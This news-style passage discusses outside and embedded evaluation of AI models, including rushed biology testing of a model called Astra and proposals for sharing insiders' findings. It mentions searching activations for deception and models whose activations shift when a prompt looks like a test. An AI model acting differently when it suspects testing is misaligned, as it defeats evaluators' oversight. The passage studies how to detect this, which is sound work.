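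But outsiders often get too little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with Astra before its release. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and got only four days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, told NPR that evaluators are rushed because the companies have all the bargaining power. He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to specify how extensive they should be.

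More time and more testers would not have revealed what happened in July, because OpenAI never offered HPIM to customers and only people inside the company could read the agents' messages and reasoning. Training runs, unreleased checkpoints and internal monitors are also visible only inside the company, so a small team with deep access can find things there that API customers cannot, however many of them there are.

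The weakness of a small team is that everyone else depends on its judgement and its relationship with the developer. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access has drawbacks. If Goodfire reported finding no sign of deception in a model's activations, other researchers couldn't repeat the analysis. They also might never hear about a result that OpenAI considered confidential.

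A developer could reduce this dependence by letting the insiders publish something that outsiders can test. If an embedded team finds that a model's activations change when a prompt looks like a test, and that certain phrases cause the change, it could publish those phrases without revealing any activations. After the model's release, anyone with API access could check whether removing the phrases changes the model's behaviour. Outsiders could also send suspicious conversations to the embedded team, which could replay them on the right checkpoint and report what it found.

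The European Commission could go further and appoint its own evaluators, who would have inside access without relying on the developer's goodwill. They would still have to persuade the Commission to publish their findings.
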